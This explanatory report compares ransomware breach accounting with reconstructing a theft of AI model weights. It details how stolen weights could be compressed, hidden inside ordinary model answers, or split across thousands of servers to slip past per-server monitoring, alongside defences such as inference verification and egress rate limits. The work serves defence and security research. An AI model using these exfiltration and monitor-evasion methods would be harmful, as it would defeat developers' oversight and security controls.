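Capita's experts needed seven months and up to 147 full-time workers to aggregate the stolen data. The company argued that criminals were therefore unlikely to extract much from it. But finding a few hundred passport scans in a terabyte of disordered files is far easier than listing everyone in them, and may take only a simple search.

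### Advanced

In August 2022, attackers stole about 19 GB of data from Advanced, which supplies software to British health and care providers. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Advanced gives two counts of affected people, 82,946 and 79,404. The lower count leaves out 3,542 people who had died, because data protection law covers only the living. Anyone comparing Advanced with another company needs to know whether each company's count includes people who had died.

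Advanced thought the count of 79,404 still contained duplicates but said it couldn't remove them accurately, so the figure is probably too high. Stopping there was reasonable, because looser matching would have started to merge records of different patients.

Reading the stolen files gave a count of 79,404 affected people, far lower than estimates made without them would have been. Advanced estimated that its health and care systems handled data on 25 to 30 million people, so assuming that the attackers took everything they could reach would have given a figure more than 300 times too high. Knowing which products the attackers had copied from would have brought the estimate much closer. They took data only from Staffplan and Caresys, while two other products held about 95% of the personal data. If people were spread across the products in the same way as the data, Staffplan and Caresys held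 records on at most 1.5 million people, and narrowing the count further required reading the files.

### American counts that grew after notification

Covenant Health, a Catholic hospital group based in Massachusetts, discovered an attack on 26 May 2025. In a filing on 11 July, it reported that 7,864 people were affected, including 4,659 in Maine (Office of the Maine Attorney General, *Data Breach Notices*, 2025). In December the group raised the count to 478,188, including 284,529 in Maine, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Covenant Health Ransomware Attack Victim Count Increases by 5,980%* (2025).

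The July filing came 46 days after discovery, within the 60 days that HIPAA allows. Covenant was still reviewing the files, so the number counted only the people identified so far. Maine residents made up 59% of both the July and December figures. That share would probably have changed if Covenant had at first overlooked a whole hospital in another state, so it seems more likely that by July reviewers had read only a small part of a similar mix of files. The December figure may not be final either. Covenant said only that it had completed the bulk of its analysis, although *Nearly 480,000 impacted by Covenant Health data breach* (Greig, 2026) reports that the investigation finished on 10 December.

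The count for Conduent grew even more. Attackers were in the network of the company, which processes documents and payments for American health programmes, from October 2024 to January 2025. In late 2025, the federal health department's list of breaches listed 42,616 people as affected, teiss reports, while Conduent had told Oregon that about 10.5 million were affected nationwide and Texas that 14,791,500 Texans were. The federal entry later rose to 62,224,658, according to the HIPAA Guide's *Conduent Business Services Confirms 2024 Data Breach Affected 62.2 Million Individuals*. That is about 1,460 times the original number.

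The Texas figure exceeded the supposed national total of 10.5 million, so that total must have been out of date or have covered only some of Conduent's clients. State filings are also easy to misread. Tom's Guide's *Massive government tech data breach expands to more than 25 million more* took the 10.5 million as a count of Oregon residents and found it strange, since the state has fewer than five million. Maine's form has separate fields for residents and for everyone affected, and Conduent's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* gives 374 residents and leaves the national total blank. Anyone who adds up state filings has to check whether each state publishes its resident count or the national total.

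A proposed settlement from October 2026 suggests one reason why the count took so long. Coker (2026), in *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action*, reports that the settlement divides the people affected into about 22 million with data in readily accessible files and about 40 million with data in complex backup files. Investigators who began with the accessible files would have missed most of the people, however carefully they counted. The British Library's attackers also took database backups, which present the same difficulty. The settlement describes Conduent's backups as not readily accessible to outsiders, but the two sides negotiated that wording. If Conduent's investigators could eventually read the files, thieves with enough time might be able to read them too.

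Different authorities can also receive different totals for the same attack. Woodfords Family Services told Maine in March 2026 that 8,073 people were affected and later raised the count to 41,984, but it reported 38,061 to the federal health department (The HIPAA Journal, *Woodfords Family Services Data Breach Affected Almost 42,000 Individuals*, 2026). The federal figure covers people whose electronic health information was involved. The other 3,923 may be staff or others without health records in the files.

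The number of letters sent is a poor estimate of any of these counts. Woodfords issued a substitute notice instead of individual letters for 33,911 people. Change Healthcare's final total was about 192.7 million people, but the company couldn't find addresses for everyone affected in New Hampshire, according to *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million* in Becker's Hospital Review.

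### Why an accurate byte total doesn't give the number of people

It is tempting to divide volume by people and use the result as a rule of thumb.

| Count | Volume | People | Volume per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capita, January 2024 | 974.84 GB | 4,037,496 | 241 kB |
| Capita, September 2024 | 974.84 GB | 6,656,037 | 146 kB |
| Advanced, without the deceased | 19 GB | 79,404 | 239 kB |
| Conduent | 8.5 TB, as the attackers claimed | 62,224,658 | 137 kB |

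The numbers of people per gigabyte are surprisingly close, but all three companies process records about other organisations' customers or patients. Applying these ratios to the 447 GB from the firm with servers A and B would give between 1.9 and 3.3 million affected people, even if the firm has only a few thousand staff and customers. Capita's ratio fell by 39% when the company corrected its count of affected people, although the volume of data hadn't changed.

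The number of people also doesn't grow in step with the volume, because most people appear in more than one file. Suppose a share f of the files left the network, chosen at random, and a person appears in k of the files. The probability that at least one of those k files left is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share of files that left | Person in 1 file | Person in 5 files | Person in 20 files |
|---|---|---|---|
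| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 86% | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last row corresponds to the firm's 447 GB out of a candidate set of 520 GB, if the stolen files were a random 86% of the set. If most people appear in several files, the firm can safely count everyone in the candidate set, because nearly all of them would appear in at least one stolen file. Doubling or halving the volume estimate might barely change the number of people.

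Attackers don't choose files at random, so a theft of personnel folders exposes more people per gigabyte than the formula suggests. The formula also gives only the chance that some detail about a person was stolen, not which detail. Capita classed only about 9,400 of the people for whom it was the data controller as high risk, for example because their name was stored with a passport number or health information.

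An organisation that has to report before its reviewers finish can say that its count is partial. If reviewers have found 20,000 people in a random tenth of the files, the total could range from 20,000, if the remaining files mention only those people, to about 200,000, if each person appears in only one file.

Reading another random sample can narrow this range, using a method that biologists apply to animal populations. If one sample contains n₁ people, the other n₂, and m people appear in both, the total is roughly

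n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two samples each contain 20,000 people and 4,000 are in both, the estimate is 100,000. It tends to be too low because people who appear in many files are more likely to be in both samples. It could be far too low if neither sample includes a large database, so reviewers should open the databases, backups and biggest spreadsheets first and use sampling only for the rest.

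## What the ransomware record implies for reconstructing a theft of AI model weights

The owner of a stolen AI model knows its size to the byte, and the model contains no list of people for investigators to count. This makes one part of the investigation much simpler than in any of the ransomware cases, but other parts are harder.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research organisation, argued that weights deserve special protection because they are the product of a developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing. The report also introduced five security levels that later work uses. The highest, SL5, describes a system that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states.

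### How large a stolen copy would be

A model's weights are numbers called parameters, and their total size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. One with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, close to the total amount of data that left Capita's network.

Leading developers generally keep the sizes of their models secret. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report mentions "multi-terabyte model weights". Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* puts a model the size of Anthropic's Fable at 6 trillion parameters, or 6 TB at one byte per parameter, but this is an outsider's estimate.

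A thief would probably compress the weights before sending them. Many models use BF16, a two-byte format with one bit for a number's sign, seven for its digits and eight for its exponent, which sets the scale. The signs and digits are almost random and hardly compress, but the exponents often repeat. *ZipServ* (2026) found only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information in the eight exponent bits of three open models, and *LCT* (2026) found 2.58 to 2.70 in a fourth. An exact copy therefore needs about 10.6 of the original 16 bits per weight, a compression ratio of 1.51, at least with methods that treat each weight separately. The working program in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) comes close to this limit. Weights that already take only one byte have shorter exponents, so this ratio doesn't apply to them.

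A thief may also accept a slightly worse model in exchange for a smaller file. Developers commonly run models at a half or a quarter of their original precision. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed models much further, assuming that a thief can repair some of the damage afterwards with extra training. They measured the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

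| Bits per parameter | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | Evidence that the copy would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 2 TB | This is the original |
| 10.6 | 93 GB | 1.3 TB | Lossless compression gives an exact copy |
| 8 | 70 GB | 1 TB | Developers commonly run models at this precision |
| 4 | 35 GB | 500 GB | Developers sometimes run models at this precision |
| 3 | 26 GB | 376 GB | A 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% instead of 70.5% |
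| 1.15 | 10 GB | 144 GB | A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54.9% instead of 56.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 GB | 12.5 GB | The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model still matched closely, but nobody tested the model |

The lower rows are the least certain. The 7-billion-parameter model had only a twentieth of the smaller model's repair training, so its fall to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter, which looks much worse than the smaller model's result at 1.15 bits, isn't directly comparable. Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress, mainly because the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model changed so little. It is unknown how well compressed models with 70 billion or a trillion parameters would answer questions.

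An investigator could reasonably assume 4 bits per parameter if the stolen copy had to work immediately, and about 1 bit if the thief had the time and computers to repair it. The investigator should state which assumption they used, because a trillion-parameter model would take up 500 GB under the first and less than 150 GB under the second.

A thief who already has an earlier version of the model may need to steal less data, because the differences between the two versions can be enough to rebuild the newer one. In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025), the differences between successive versions saved during training compressed to as little as 38% of their original size, compared with about 66% for complete BF16 weights.

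### Testing whether a complete copy could have left

Let m be the size of the smallest useful copy, and U an upper bound on the unexplained data that left the network since the weights were first stored there. If

U < m,

a complete copy did not leave by the monitored route in that time.

Some errors that distort a ransomware estimate can't cause a developer to wrongly rule out a theft of weights. Protocol overhead and resent files make U too high, which can only prevent the developer from ruling out a theft. The compression ratio, the largest uncertainty at the firm with servers A and B, is already included in m. A developer could wrongly rule out a theft if U is too low, for example because logs expired, a counter overflowed or nobody counted a second internet line.

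Most of the ransomware estimates are lower bounds, so they can't be used as the upper bound U. The British Library's estimate of 440 GB would have seemed to rule out the theft of a 500 GB file, but the attackers later published 573 GB. DPP Law's estimate of zero would have seemed to rule out the theft of a model of any size.

One way to get an upper bound is to compare the traffic with normal days. Suppose a group of servers sends 1,000 GB a day on average, with a standard deviation, s, of 100 GB over n = 30 ordinary days. If days vary independently, the standard error of the excess over a theft window of d days is

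s × √(d + d²/n).

If the total in the window is exactly what is normally expected, 1.645 times this error gives a 95% upper bound on what a thief could have added. The other method is to physically limit the link's speed, which makes the bound that maximum speed multiplied by the length of the window. The table compares the two methods, using a limit of 1 megabit per second for the second.

| Theft window | Upper bound from comparing with normal days | Upper bound from the limited link |
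|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 167 GB | 11 GB |
| 7 days | 483 GB | 76 GB |
| 30 days | 1,274 GB | 324 GB |
| 90 days | 3,121 GB | 972 GB |

For a trillion-parameter model, the comparison with normal days rules out a 500 GB copy sent within a week, but not a 1 TB copy sent over a month or a 144 GB copy sent even in a single day. Over the limited link, a 144 GB copy would take more than 13 days to send, a 500 GB copy more than 46 days and a 1 TB copy more than 92 days.

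The comparison also fails if the thief was already sending data during the 30 "ordinary" days, as a patient attacker might well have been, because the stolen data then counts as normal. The physical limit doesn't depend on knowing what is normal, so it is much better evidence against a slow theft.

### Weights hidden in normal answers

Servers that answer users' questions have to send data out all day. An attacker who controls such a server can hide small pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary. The hidden data adds nothing to the unexplained total, so investigators also have to allow for what the explained traffic could contain. If X is the upper bound on unexplained traffic, E the explained traffic and k the largest share of it that could carry hidden data, then

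U = X + kE.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce k. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of requests and checks whether the model would have given the answers that were sent. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the check has to allow small differences, and an attacker can hide data only within them. On one open model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced k to less than 0.5%. At that level, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends about 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of roughly one.

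Such a service sends 30 TB over 30 days, and 0.5% of that is 150 GB. If almost no traffic was unexplained, the developer could rule out a 500 GB copy but not a 144 GB one.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests a newer version of the check that adds up weak evidence over many answers. The chance of ever raising a false alarm was set to at most 1%. In simulations on four models, the check caught every attacker who didn't know the random numbers used to choose each token (a word or part of a word), typically within 6 to 14 answers. It missed some attackers who did know them and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, sending 1 TB would take about 270 trillion tokens, which is far too slow for most weight thefts but easily fast enough to leak a password.

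Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs of requests and answers are append-only, so nobody can change or delete an entry, and that the attacker can't predict which answers the trusted server will check. If an attacker can delete the logs, the developer is in much the same position as a ransomware victim with a wiped server.

### What developers say they limit and record

In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on the speed at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are large, transferring them under such limits would either take a long time or stand out, and security systems could then block the transfer. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough that a thief who had broken into much of the network would still find it very difficult to finish before being noticed. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn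 how data flows out of its internal systems. An investigator would need the same knowledge to separate explained from unexplained traffic.

The February 2026 risk report also lists central logging, automatic alerts and rules that stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's control. It says these protections don't cover some attackers, including sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. These attackers are probably also the most capable of a slow theft.

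Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, describes a prototype that checks whether answers on its live service came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which makes later changes detectable. The signing has already revealed one harmless fault. By January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work. These records may be more useful for a reconstruction than the speed limits, if the company keeps them long enough.

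OpenAI also tightened its network security in 2025. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), parts of its infrastructure have no physical connection to outside networks. Such a policy should make a theft easier to reconstruct, because investigators would have almost no normal outbound traffic to subtract.

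*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft written with security staff from several AI companies, is the most detailed public proposal. Developers would keep the weights in isolated enclaves and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave them, even if every other defence failed. Each developer would set the limit according to the size of its model. At about 254 kilobits per second, a 1 TB copy would take a year to leave. If 144 GB is enough for a useful copy, the limit would have to be about 37 kilobits per second to give the same protection, which leaves much less room for legitimate work.

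The draft assumes that a model is much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave. This may hold for a research enclave, but a service with millions of users can easily send out more data each day than its model takes up. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the outbound data, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and say that a developer needs other controls if the assumption doesn't hold.

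Any transfer above the limit would have to be made on encrypted drives. An investigator would then also need a record of every drive that left the building, because the network counter can't measure data carried on them.

It isn't clear how soon developers will isolate their systems this way. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

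### How a theft of weights differs from a ransomware attack

| Question | Ransomware | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which files did the thief want? | Thousands of documents, selected by the tool's settings | A few large files of known size |
| When did they leave? | Usually hours or days before the ransom note | Possibly over months, with no note to prompt a search |
| How much normal traffic hides the theft? | Often little, especially at night | Hundreds of gigabytes a day or more on servers that answer users |
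| Which program sent the data? | SRUM may show this on desktop Windows | Linux, which most AI clusters run, keeps no such record by default |
| Is part of the data useful? | Yes, even one folder can do harm | Much less than a complete copy |
| Can anyone check the estimate later? | Sometimes, from a leak or the attackers' storage | Only if a copy turns up |

Given the first row, investigators don't need to recover filters, restore old backups or guess the mix of file types to find out what the thief could have taken. They also have little reason to work out which files an interrupted upload had reached. The 447 GB stolen from the firm with servers A and B could do serious damage even without the remaining 73 GB, but a model missing 14% of its weights may not work at all. A determined thief might be able to repair it, though.

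An attacker can split a large file into many small transfers. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, that is only 100 MB per server, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. An investigator who checked each server separately might find nothing unusual, so the test has to use the total for the whole data centre.

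A thief who steals weights may also leave fewer traces on each server. A ransomware attacker has to read documents from a disk, and SRUM or a forensic search may show this. A server that runs a model already has the weights in memory, so a thief may not need to open the files again. But heavily compressing the weights takes a lot of computing, and Brown and colleagues point out that a developer might notice it.

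Slowness has a cost for the thief as well. A copy that takes a year to arrive may be out of date by then, and each extra day is another chance of being caught. How much this helps depends on how good the monitoring is. If the chance of detection on any one day is p, a theft that lasts T days goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ.

If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a 200-day theft would escape detection 82% of the time. At 1% a day, it would escape 13% of the time. Nobody knows the true daily chance, and it probably rises with the speed of the transfer.

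### What could replace a leak site

A state that steals a model would rather use it quietly than publish it, so the developer would probably never have a leak to compare with its estimate of how much was stolen.

Public incidents don't fill the gap, because the best-known recent ones involved access to models, not theft of their weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors obtained a key that gave them unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from leading models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The upper-bound test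 can't detect distillation, because the answers are traffic the developer meant to send. Neither incident is evidence that nobody has ever stolen a leading model's weights.

If a stolen copy turned up, a hidden mark in the weights could help to date the theft. Brown and colleagues tested a mark that records when and where a copy was stored. They could still read it without error after brief further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. A developer that marked each server's copy differently could learn which server the weights were stolen from and roughly when. But it would need the stolen weights themselves to read the mark, and a state that stole them would have good reason to keep them hidden.

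### Whether ransomware is a useful benchmark

Attackers have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of ordinary organisations before anyone stopped them, including nearly 1 TB each from Genea and Capita. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is also about 1 TB, so its size alone doesn't protect it from theft over a fast, unrestricted connection.

The record also shows what can go wrong. A developer's firewall could have the same logging faults as DPP Law's or Medlab's, and both faults are easy to check for in advance. Ransomware attackers make little effort to hide how much data they send. If investigators miss these thefts because of poor records, they would be unlikely to detect a more careful thief from the same records.

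However, applying an error rate from these cases to weights would be a mistake. The published volume was within about a third of the recorded traffic at the British Library and Genea, but in both cases investigators knew that an attack had happened and roughly when to look. A developer may know neither. The two ratios also measure how closely one volume matched another, whereas the developer mainly needs to know whether the total could have exceeded the size of the smallest useful copy. If that copy were 500 GB, an error of a third would matter a great deal with an upper bound of 450 GB but not with one of 10 GB.

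The comparison can also understate what a well-prepared AI developer could prove about a theft. A regional pathology business and a small law firm had little reason to record every outbound byte, but an AI company can put its weights behind a single network link and design that link to be measured. The ransomware record is therefore probably a fair guide only to thefts from victims who haven't prepared.

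A developer can test in advance how accurately it would estimate the amount of data taken in a theft. Thiergart and colleagues build on an American government security control that already calls for regular exfiltration tests. In such a test, one team could send a file of random data, as large as a compressed model, out of a system that holds no real weights. It could send the file all at once in one trial and over a month in another. A second team, told neither the date nor the size, would then estimate from the surviving records how much data had left. Repeating the test would give the developer a set of estimates with the true volume known for each, which the ransomware cases almost never provide.
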